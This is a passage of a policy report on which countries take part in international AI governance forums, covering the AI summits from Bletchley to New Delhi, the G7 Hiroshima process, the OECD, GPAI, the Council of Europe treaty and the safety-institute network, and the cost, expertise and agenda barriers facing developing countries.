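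The number 89 is the most confusing because it refers to two different counts. A list that an Indian embassy published for the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 89 entries, of which 87 are countries. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU. Adding IFAD brings this to the later total of 91.

The longer list that India's foreign ministry published for the AI Impact Summit has 92 entries, 90 of which are countries. All 90 are UN members, so 103 UN members had not endorsed the declaration. Colombia is out of alphabetical order, after Croatia, which suggests that someone added it later. Many reports give the earlier total of 91 entries, which would put the number of UN members that had not endorsed at 104.

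The 90 countries include 12 African states, 24 from the Asia-Pacific group, 16 from Eastern Europe, 13 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 25 from the Western group. Thirty-nine of them had not been on the Paris list, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia. Russia endorsed a summit text for the first time.

The rest of the newcomers were mostly developing countries. Eight were African (Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Mauritius, Mozambique, Seychelles and Tanzania) and ten were from Latin America and the Caribbean, including Cuba and Paraguay. Six were India's neighbours: Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal and Sri Lanka. The list also includes several pairs of governments that agree on little else, such as Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and Cuba and the United States.

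#### Who was missing

Some of the countries missing from the New Delhi list are very large, and their histories with the summits differ:

- **Nigeria** had endorsed all three earlier texts. It is the only country to have done so and then not endorsed the fourth.
- **South Africa** had endorsed only the Paris statement.
- **Türkiye** had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts but has endorsed nothing since.
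- **Pakistan** has endorsed none of the four.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thailand and Vietnam are not on the list. Of the G20's 19 countries, only Argentina, South Africa and Türkiye are missing.

The list alone does not show whether India did not invite a missing government, the government stayed away, or it attended but declined to endorse. Pakistan's relations with the host are an obvious possible explanation for its absence, since the two countries had fought a short armed conflict in May 2025. Invitation-only summits are vulnerable to this problem because the host's disputes can affect who is invited. Nothing similar explains the absence of Nigeria, one of the three African countries that had regularly taken part in the summits.

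According to press reports, 118 countries attended the New Delhi summit. The Advisory Body's count of excluded countries is also 118, but this is a coincidence, and the two groups of countries are not the same. If the attendance figure refers to governments, at least 28 of them attended without endorsing the declaration.

### The four summits compared

The table uses the ministerial statement for Seoul because it is the broader of that summit's two texts. It uses the official lists described above for Paris and New Delhi. The Bletchley column omits New Zealand's late endorsement.

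| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Host | United Kingdom | South Korea and United Kingdom | France, with India | India |
| Countries reported as attending | 28 | 19 at the ministers' session | More than 90 | 118 |
| **UN members endorsing** | **28** | **27** | **57** | **90** |
| African (of 54) | 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
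| Asia-Pacific (of 54) | 9 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| Eastern European (of 23) | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Latin American and Caribbean (of 33) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Western European and Others (of 29) | 13 | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| EU members among the endorsers | 6 | 5 | 27 | 27 |
| Other endorsers | EU | EU | EU, African Union Commission, Vatican | EU, IFAD |
| UN members not endorsing | 165 | 166 | 136 | 103 |

Participation from outside Europe grew far more with the move to New Delhi than with the move to Paris. Excluding EU members, there were 22 endorsing countries at Bletchley, 22 at Seoul, 30 in Paris and 63 in New Delhi.

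Four times as many African countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one, but Africa's share of endorsers rose only from 11 to 13 per cent because the total number more than tripled. African countries make up 28 per cent of the UN's membership. The share from Latin America and the Caribbean doubled from 7 to 14 per cent, with almost all of the increase coming at New Delhi.

Eighteen countries have endorsed the main text at all four summits: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The total is 19 if New Zealand's late endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration counts. The United States is not on the list because it did not sign in Paris, and China is not because it did not endorse the Seoul statement. Kenya and Rwanda are the only African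 countries on the list, and Chile is the only Latin American one.

According to these lists, 96 UN members, about half of the total, have not endorsed any of the four texts. Of the 96, 39 are African. The late signatures in Paris could reduce the 96 by at most four.

The last two hosts each brought in many of their neighbours. All of France's EU partners signed in Paris, and six of India's neighbours endorsed a summit text for the first time in New Delhi. This pattern would be expected if invitations depend on the host, because a host has more diplomatic contact with nearby governments and more reason to want them at its event. But proximity only partly explains the New Delhi endorsements. Many of the new endorsers were far from India, and the text, which mostly "takes note" of voluntary schemes, was easier to endorse than a declaration with firmer commitments.

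### Geneva, June 2027

If the choice of host affects who takes part, there is little reason to expect a large increase in African or Latin American participation at the coming summits. Switzerland will host the next one, and Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028. By then, three hosts or co-hosts will have come from the Western group (the United Kingdom, France and Switzerland), three from the Asia-Pacific group (South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates) and none from the other three groups.

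Velasco and colleagues describe the way governments have chosen hosts so far as ad hoc. They suggested rotating the summit between regions, with countries in each region bidding to host it. But only members of their proposed core group could bid, so when Africa's or Latin America's turn came, no country there would be eligible. This problem would disappear if countries outside the core group could host, or if the group included at least one member from each region.

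The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo conference centre. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and its two priorities as using AI for general prosperity and keeping it trustworthy and safe. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. Her job includes helping to shape the summit's strategy and bringing in senior participants from Switzerland and abroad.

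Swiss officials have promised an inclusive meeting that will unite "the world's diversity of voices", and told reporters they had named the summit after Geneva partly to express neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says it expects governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society to take part. But as of August 2026, it had not published a list of invited governments or a rule for choosing them, or promised to invite every UN member.

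Preparations for the Geneva summit may be more open than the summit itself. The Road to Geneva events beforehand will include consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Countries that take part could influence the agenda months before the summit. That might matter more than attending in June if the Swiss finish their main text as early as the British and French did. But open consultations only help governments that have the staff to follow them, and those governments are more likely to have attended the earlier summits too.

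Some of the people organisers consulted about the Geneva summit made a similar point. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a consultation report for the Swiss government, concluded that inclusivity has to be built into the preparations, not just into the event itself. Respondents also called for more cooperation between richer and poorer countries, and among poorer countries themselves, with a role for the UN and the development banks. But access for smaller and developing countries was one of several secondary themes, alongside AI literacy and adoption by small businesses. The main themes included the military use of AI and its effect on human rights.

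The Geneva summit should be easier for small states to attend, because most UN members already keep a diplomatic mission in the city and could send someone without paying for a flight. That person would still need an invitation from Switzerland.

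## The G7 Hiroshima process and other groups with limited membership

The G7 has a fixed membership, unlike the AI summits, where each host draws up a new guest list. When the G7 took up AI in 2023, its seven countries and the European Union produced the Hiroshima process texts, and other governments could do little except support them afterwards. Nearly 60 other countries have since done so through a group that Japan runs.

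### How the G7 wrote the principles and the code

The Hiroshima AI Process began in May 2023, when G7 leaders met in Hiroshima under Japan's presidency. Generative AI was spreading quickly, and they wanted a common approach to it. According to *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), a chapter of the annual white paper from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the G7 then held intensive discussions, published interim results in September and completed a package in December.

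The two best-known texts came out on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. They are a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, both for organisations developing advanced AI. Both are voluntary and cover the same 11 points, with more detail in the code. Among other things, developers should look for risks before and after they release a model, publish what it can and cannot do, and help users recognise AI-generated content.

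Outsiders had some chance to comment. Earlier that October, Japan described the state of the drafts at a UN internet conference in Kyoto, where speakers from governments outside the G7 expressed support. In a statement on 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the finished principles and code, and told their ministers to consult more widely, including with governments in developing and emerging economies. That consultation came after the principles and code were finished, but it could still affect the rest of the December package, which added an OECD analysis of risks, principles for everyone who uses or builds AI, and some joint projects.

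### Which companies report, and who checks

The code had no monitoring at first. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to track which developers applied it. The OECD responded with a questionnaire, which it opened to companies on 7 February 2025.

A company that takes part must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate and repeat the exercise each year. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true, so although the OECD can remove a company from its list for acting against its own report, the evidence would probably have to come from journalists, researchers or the company's former staff.

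When the questionnaire opened, 13 companies had promised to complete it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). In April 2025 the OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations, seven of them Japanese companies. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists 25 reports for the first round.

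The second version, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, is meant for a much wider range of organisations. It is simpler for small businesses and has separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral, India's Infosys and many smaller European companies, but none of China's leading developers. The OECD asked organisations to submit their reports by 1 September 2026 if they wanted to be in its next review. More reports will not necessarily mean more information about frontier AI, because a retailer that only uses someone else's model can now file one.

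### The Friends Group, from 49 members to 66

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting in Paris in May 2024. Newsday reported that he said 49 countries and regions were participating but named none of them. The founders can be worked out from two later publications by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, using the membership list in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) and the joining dates in *News & Updates*.

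| Date | Members | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, at the launch | 49 | 36 of the OECD's 38 members, 12 other countries and the EU |
| By December 2024 | 55 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia, Viet Nam |
| By October 2025 | 58 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt |
| By March 2026 | 66 | Eight more, including Peru and Switzerland |

No African country was among the founders, though Kenya joined within two weeks. Peru and Switzerland were not on the October 2025 list, but they must have joined by the group's meeting in March 2026, because both sent ministers and Brazil was the only observer country there.

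Of the 57 countries on the October list, 24 were from the Western European and Others group, 13 from the Asia-Pacific group, 12 from Eastern Europe, five from Latin America and three from Africa. Africa's share, about 5 per cent, was even lower than its share of endorsers at the New Delhi summit. The G20 countries missing from the list were Brazil, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

The group has done best in Southeast Asia, where eight of ASEAN's 11 members had joined by October 2025. Six of the eight (all except Indonesia and Singapore) were among the 118 countries in none of the forums that the UN advisory body counted. Japan's diplomacy probably explains much of this. As with the summits, the country in charge has brought in governments that it already works with closely. Japan has a separate AI initiative with ASEAN, and its foreign ministry's *AI Diplomacy* describes a week-long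 visit programme for AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries. The programme overlapped with the Friends Group's meeting in March 2026.

To join the group, a government must support the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process. This condition is loose enough to admit Laos and Viet Nam, both one-party states, although the G7 leaders' 2023 statement listed democratic values among the principles they wanted to protect. Because the condition is so easy to meet, membership is weak evidence of what a government thinks about any particular rule.

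Attendance at the group's in-person meetings has fallen as its membership has grown. About 40 countries and regions sent officials to the first meeting in February 2025, when the group had 55 members, according to *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. At the second, in March 2026, 34 of the 66 members took part and only nine countries sent ministers, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Some of the absent governments may have joined the online meetings that the group holds during the year.

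### What the Friends do

Members share information and train one another's officials. At the end of the March meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an Action Plan for the following year, consisting entirely of voluntary activities. Under the plan:

- The OECD, Japan and Thailand hold workshops on the OECD principles and the company questionnaire.
- Japan, Egypt and Singapore lead seminars on AI governance, together with companies and nonprofits.
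- Japan and Singapore lead a study of how the Hiroshima code fits with other frameworks, including ASEAN's guide to AI governance.
- The World Bank and Japan run courses in Japan for members that want to build up their AI skills and infrastructure.

The governments of Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand are named as leading activities. Most of the other leaders belong to the Partners' Community, a parallel group of companies and organisations that had 38 members in March 2026. The plan's annex describes 20 sets of activities. Only two come from government ministries or regulators, one in Singapore and one in Thailand. Many of the rest describe work that a company was doing anyway. Autodesk, for example, lists its existing trust principles and its free software for students.

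Very little of the plan concerns the most capable models. The clearest exception is a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, which the European nonprofit SaferAI offered to hold. Singapore also proposed a session on the risks of AI agents. A training course may well be more useful than a discussion of frontier risk to a government with few AI specialists, but it gives that government no say over the companies that build frontier models.

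### What the Friends cannot do

The G7 finished the principles and the code before the Friends Group existed, so joining the group gives a country no part in writing them. In their 2023 statement, the G7 leaders promised to review the two texts and update them as necessary, with "ongoing inclusive multistakeholder consultations". They did not specify who would approve an update, but since the texts are the G7's own, presumably the G7 decides and may consult others.

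The history of the questionnaire supports this reading. The G7 countries agreed on its final version in December 2024, when the Friends Group already had 55 members. For the 2026 revision, the OECD tested a draft with organisations from seven countries and took comments from individual experts. A company in the pilot therefore had a more direct way to change the questions than a government in the Friends Group did. The Action Plan contains no step for revising the principles or the code.

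The Friends may still have some informal influence. *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, by Ayako Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised the Japanese government, makes the best case for the process. It argues that repeated meetings, questionnaires and reports have given participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices, which summit declarations alone rarely do, and cites the three-hour breakout sessions at the March meeting as evidence. This is plausible for officials who attended, but nearly half the members did not, and a shared vocabulary does not give members a say in decisions.

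### How other groups admit members

Other groups of limited membership offer newcomers more, but some of them are harder to enter.

| Group | Can an outsider join? | Who decides? | What can a new member change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends Group | Yes, by supporting the spirit of the process | Japan leads the group | The group's activities, but not the G7's texts |
| OECD AI Principles | Yes, by adhering to them | The OECD, at the country's request | Tools for applying the principles, but not their wording |
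| GPAI | Yes, after endorsing the OECD principles | Existing members | The joint work programme |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that helped draft it can sign now; others must wait until it is in force | Existing parties and the Council's member governments | It can propose amendments, which every party must accept |
| Network of AI safety institutes | In practice, by invitation | Existing members | Shared testing methods |

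#### The OECD principles and GPAI

The OECD principles are the easiest of these to join, since a country can adhere to them without becoming an OECD member, which takes years. Uruguay, for example, did so after December 2023, but it adhered to a finished text that the OECD's members had adopted.

GPAI offered more because its members worked together on projects, but the existing members decided on each application to join. In July 2024, GPAI merged with the OECD's own work on AI. The combined body kept the name GPAI and gave the members of both organisations equal status.

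The merger made GPAI larger but hardly more diverse. Of its 28 existing member countries, 22 were already in the OECD. The other 16 OECD members joined automatically, bringing the total to 44 countries plus the EU. The six members from outside the OECD were still Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Egypt and Peru had adhered to the principles, but this was not enough for a seat, so both stayed outside GPAI at the merger, and Senegal remained its only African member.

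Countries outside GPAI can contribute to some of its work. The OECD is developing an AI Policy Toolkit with countries "beyond GPAI's direct membership" to help governments turn the principles into national policy. Thailand has hosted one workshop on the toolkit and planned a second, under the Friends Group's Action Plan, to test a prototype and collect comments from Southeast Asia. These governments can influence the advice on how to apply the principles, and that advice may matter more to Thai officials than the principles' wording.

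#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's treaty had an unusually open drafting process. The 11 non-member states in the drafting group were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Five of the 11 are Latin American, a larger presence than the region had at Bletchley or Seoul. None is African, and Japan is the only one from the UN's Asia-Pacific group.

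Before the treaty enters into force, only the Council's members, the EU and the non-members that helped draft it may sign. Afterwards, the Council's Committee of Ministers, in which its 46 governments sit, may invite any other country to join, but only if all the existing parties agree. Announcements that the treaty is open to the whole world therefore need that qualification. Mexico, which helped draft the treaty, could sign it now, but Ghana could not, and a single party could later block Ghana's invitation.

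As of late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories:

- **The European Union**, which signed on behalf of its members; none of the 27 has signed separately.
- **15 Council of Europe members:** Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
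- **Five other countries:** Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

Uruguay signed the treaty in September 2025 and is the only one of the five Latin American negotiators to have done so. The entry rules also allow Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru to sign, but they have chosen not to or have delayed. A list of signatories does not distinguish them from the African countries, which are all outside the treaty because none was in the drafting group.

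The treaty has had little legal effect so far, because only the EU has ratified it and it needs four more ratifications to enter into force. Each party can choose how the treaty covers the private sector. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to private businesses through its existing AI Act, so its ratification changes little for companies in Europe. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies directly, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

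Once the treaty is in force, any party will be able to propose an amendment on the same terms as the others, a right that the Friends Group and the OECD principles do not give their adherents. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so a small country could also block a change it disliked. This makes the treaty the strongest of these forums for a country that gets in, and one of the hardest for a latecomer to enter.

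#### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members adopted the current name. The new name omits the word "safety" and describes the work more exactly, since the institutes mostly study how to test models. The network's output grew in 2026, but Kenya remained its only African member.

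The United States brought the network's founding members together in November 2024, without an application process. All of them except Kenya had been in the Seoul leaders' session, so an invitation to that small meeting was nearly a condition of membership. Kenya's inclusion shows that the network can admit a country from outside that group when its members want to. There is no published timetable or set of criteria for joining, so the best approach for a country that hopes to join may be to start testing models and persuade a member to support it.

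Most of the network's influence comes from technical work. *活動(International)*, Japan AISI's log of its foreign activities, includes the network's mission statement of November 2024 and the evaluation reports from its second and third joint testing exercises, published in July 2025. In one of those exercises, the institutes tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili. A safeguard that works in English can fail in a language with less training data, and a group without an East African member might not have thought to test Kiswahili.

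Members also have contacts that do not depend on the network. Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 and another with OpenAI in May 2026. Each institute negotiates such agreements for itself, so a new member would not automatically get them. It would gain colleagues at institutes that already have them and a say in what the next joint exercise tests, provided it had staff able to run the tests.

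## What keeps countries out or silent

Membership lists show which governments are missing from a forum, but not why. Some were never invited. Others were invited but could not pay for the trip, or sent a delegate who stayed quiet because the government had not worked out a position. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, the UN University researcher Schoemaker (2026) distinguishes between the participation that rules permit and what a country's resources make possible. Both the rules and a lack of resources probably limit most of the absent countries.

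### Why hosts and members keep groups small

Velasco and colleagues give the fullest account of the reasons for exclusion, drawing partly on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. They argue that a small group can quickly agree on something concrete, while a universal one tends to lose focus and produce weaker texts. They would choose core members for their relevance to frontier AI development, whereas bodies such as the G7 and the OECD rely more on like-mindedness. They also worry less about leaving poorer countries out of a frontier group, because those countries already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly.

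These reasons fit some forums better than others. Neither like-mindedness nor capability explains the Bletchley guest list, which included both China and Rwanda. The argument about size has more support, since 90 countries backed the New Delhi declaration partly because it required little of them.

The people who design these forums also tend to come from countries that are already included. The summit memo was written by people at 18 institutions, none of them in Africa or Latin America, including two people at Google DeepMind. It recommends bringing the leading AI companies into the core group, possibly as observers. That plan would probably give Google, but not Nigeria, a place in the discussions on advanced AI.

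Even the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence called selectivity "understandable at an early stage", while governments are still experimenting and some are more comfortable with the technology than others, but it objected to selectivity that continues after that. Schoemaker complains that each group decides its own membership, so countries outside it have no standing to object. This is workable for governments with something to trade, such as minerals or a large market. Schoemaker compares the others' position to waiting in a queue.

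### The cost of following many forums

Accepting an invitation takes money and staff time. In 2026, a government that wanted to follow AI governance in person needed people in New Delhi for six days in February, in Geneva for the UN's Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, in Shanghai later that month and in New York in September. Members of the Friends Group also had a meeting in March. The Global Dialogue moves to New York in May 2027, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The Geneva AI Summit follows in June.

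AI also competes with other digital negotiations for officials' time. Schoemaker mentions a new UN mechanism on how states behave in cyberspace, a cybercrime convention that will have its own conferences, and a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's framework for digital cooperation. In a small government, the same few officials are likely to cover all of these. Raman Jit Singh Chima said at the Global Dialogue that institutions were "already strained" and that people still trying to get digital governance right were under tremendous pressure to leap ahead to AI. APC (2026), an international network of civil society organisations, published his speech afterwards.

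New forums can make exclusion worse, even when their founders want to include the countries left out of the old ones. A ministry with too few AI specialists to take part in existing forums gains little from an invitation to another. Delegates at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July warned that fragmentation could isolate emerging markets, as Chen reported in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (2026).

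Comparable figures on delegation sizes, travel budgets and refused visas are scarce, so it is hard to tell how many absences are due to a lack of money. Schoemaker describes governments that cannot afford to send anyone, but does not count them. The available numbers are only indirect evidence. Near the end of the 2025 UN Environment Assembly, 26 states had still not named a delegation, and nearly half of the Friends Group missed its March meeting. All of these governments were entitled to attend, but some may have been absent because they had other priorities, not because they lacked money.

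Language probably also makes it harder for some countries to take part. Okolo and Raji note that many of the top universities for AI are in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that many AI courses are in English. An official from Mozambique or Laos may therefore have to learn the subject in a second language and then negotiate in it. However, this evidence is about education, and the effect on negotiations is an inference.

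Okolo and Raji recommend that developing countries budget for travel to meetings and build regional AI policy centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. Velasco and colleagues suggest that a permanent secretariat for the summits could reduce the paperwork for countries with few resources. Officials currently have to start again with each new host.

### Missing expertise

A delegate admitted to a forum still needs advice from someone who can read a technical draft and explain what it would mean for their country. A national AI strategy is a rough sign that a government has such people. Okolo and Raji list 13 African countries that had a strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. Five of them (Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal) were in at least one of the seven initiatives that the Advisory Body counted in 2024. Of Africa's other 41 UN members, only South Africa was in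 any of the seven.

This strong association does not prove that a lack of expertise kept the other countries out. A government may write a strategy because it attended a summit, and larger economies are more likely both to have strategies and to be invited. Having a strategy also does not guarantee entry. Bangladesh, Pakistan, Thailand and Vietnam all had national strategies or plans, according to Okolo and Raji, but were among the 118 countries outside the forums.

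A country without an AI strategy can still endorse a summit text. Eight African countries did so for the first time in New Delhi, and five of them (Botswana, Gambia, Mozambique, Seychelles and Tanzania) were not among the 13 with strategies. Endorsing a finished declaration takes much less preparation than proposing changes to a draft, so a lack of expertise probably does more to keep countries silent during drafting than to stop them from endorsing the result.

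The gap is widest in the Pacific. Okolo and Raji found that no Pacific island country had a separate framework for governing AI in mid-2025, although Fiji planned to have one by 2027 and Papua New Guinea was working on one. These governments put most of their effort into basic digital services because their countries are remote and have poor infrastructure.

Knowledge of frontier models is even scarcer. Only nine countries have their own seat in the international network of AI safety institutes. Another 26 are represented through the European Union, and the remaining 158 UN members have no representation. A testing institute needs engineers, computing power and pre-release access to models. Companies grant that access through agreements with individual institutes, such as Japan's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. They have little reason to sign one with a government that cannot yet run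 the tests.

Many countries struggle to hire engineers because so many of the best people leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. They add that employers in the developing world cannot match the salaries and resources that companies in richer countries offer.

Exclusion is also self-reinforcing, because countries gain expertise by taking part. Members of the safety institutes' network learn from one another's tests, and Velasco and colleagues would count a concentration of expert talent as a reason to include a country in the summits' core group. Kenya's membership of the network shows that a country can still get in.

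### Agendas and drafts settled before most countries arrive

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating, and that they could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). Her country was among the 118 and has endorsed none of the four summit texts.

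Her description fits the early forums well. Officials had settled the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement and the Hiroshima code before most eventual supporters arrived. A country that joined at the public stage could accept or reject the text but had almost no chance to change it.

Those who write the first draft also choose its subjects. The Advisory Body's list of neglected regional priorities included computing power, training data, armed conflict, discrimination against marginalised groups, and help for countries to build their AI capacity.

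#### How experts in different regions ranked the risks

The Advisory Body pointed to a survey as support for the claim that regions have different priorities. The UN ran the survey for it from 13 to 25 May 2024, asking AI experts how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially worse over the next 18 months, on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The 348 respondents came from 68 countries, with 175 respondents from the UN's Western European and Others group and 173 from the other four regional groups, by nationality. The table gives the average scores for seven of the harms, with their ranks among all 14 in brackets.

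| Harm | Western experts | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 4.28 (1st) | 4.13 (3rd) |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 4.06 (2nd) | 4.14 (2nd) |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 4.03 (3rd) | 4.20 (1st) |
| Discrimination | 3.79 (6th) | 3.98 (5th) |
| Corporate uses that harm customers | 3.54 (8th) | 3.83 (9th) |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields, such as medicine | 3.53 (9th) | 3.88 (6th) |
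| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 2.95 (14th) | 3.28 (13th) |

Non-Western experts were more concerned about 12 of the 14 harms than Western experts were. They ranked armed conflict first, while Western experts ranked disinformation first. But the two groups' overall rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The largest gap between their average scores, on inaccurate information, was only 0.35 points. The survey is therefore better evidence that the groups differed in their level of concern than that they had different priorities.

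The second-largest gap was over AI systems acting in ways that nobody intended, including the loss of human control. Experts from outside the Western group were more worried about this than Western ones. This gap is the most surprising, because people sometimes assume that this risk, a central concern of frontier AI safety, matters mainly to rich countries. The risk came near the bottom of both rankings, but the survey predates the wide use of AI agents.

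Dividing experts into Western and non-Western also hides differences within the non-Western group. When the UN asked about AI harms overall, the average level of concern was 4.26 among African experts, 3.93 among Western experts and 3.79 among those from the Asia-Pacific group. The African and Asia-Pacific averages were further from each other than either was from the Western average. The respondents spoke for themselves, not for governments, and the UN found most of them through its own contacts.

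#### What governments asked for

Governments' own statements are better evidence of what they would put on an agenda. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, where every state could take part, the recurring theme was universal access to AI technology, according to EJIL: Talk! This overlaps with two of the Advisory Body's neglected topics, computing power and capacity. A representative of Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, said the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology".

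Discrimination is a less clear case. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the coalition's statement, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay, speaking for itself, all called for AI grounded in human rights law. A government can object to discrimination without using any of those words. Still, bringing more states into a forum would probably make access to technology a larger part of its agenda, but might do little for the rights of marginalised groups.

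### Decisions taken outside every forum

A country that joined every forum would still have no say in many of the most important decisions, because companies make them. The Advisory Body observed that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most countries acting alone. A company can change a model before anyone uses it, while a national regulator can normally act only within its own country.

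At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They publicly promised to adopt frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models and to present those frameworks at the Paris summit. Velasco and colleagues call this the first genuinely global agreement among advanced AI companies. The regions they list do not include Africa or Latin America, since the leading developers are elsewhere.

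The commitments are a form of governance in which most states have no role. Governments at the summit pressed the companies to make them, but each company writes its own framework and decides how to apply it. If a company falls short, its home government can at least threaten to legislate, and so can the EU, because of its large market. The company has little to lose by ignoring complaints from countries such as Bolivia or Chad.

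AI companies can reach governments more easily than most governments can reach them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the same Security Council session as Kayikwamba Wagner and urged governments to cooperate. Small states have no comparable way to take part when a company decides whether to release a model.

#### The United States–China dialogue

The United States and China have also begun to deal with each other directly on AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

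The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Otherwise the two governments' announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Each refers to the "next exchange", in November, which implies that officials had already talked.

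This arrangement leaves out 191 UN members, including the other six members of the G7. An emergency line between two rivals works only if few parties are on it, so it would be odd to call all of these countries victims of exclusion. But an incident that began with an American or Chinese model could cause harm in a third country, and neither government's description of the channel mentions warning anyone else. The risk for other countries will grow if Washington and Beijing start using the dialogue to agree on rules.

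### Staying away by choice

Some governments may be absent because they care little about AI or see nothing to gain from the texts. Some have clearly chosen not to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. The OECD principles have long been open to non-members, but few have adhered to them.

Indifference to AI is not a convincing general explanation, at least now. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said in September that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN in 2026, up from five in 2022. Even if these included all 75 countries that the Advisory Body counted as inside, they must also have included about 50 of the 118 it counted as outside. Interest also appears broad in Africa, where, by Okolo and Raji's count, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI in April 2025, though only seven African countries had endorsed the Paris statement two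 months earlier.

Attendance at the Global Dialogue is stronger evidence, because attending takes more effort than mentioning AI in a speech. Participants came from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk! By the same arithmetic, about 90 or more of the 118 must have had someone there. Some of those people may have come from companies or universities rather than governments, and attending was cheap because most states already have diplomats in Geneva. Even so, most of the countries missing in 2024 did not stay away from a forum that was open to them.

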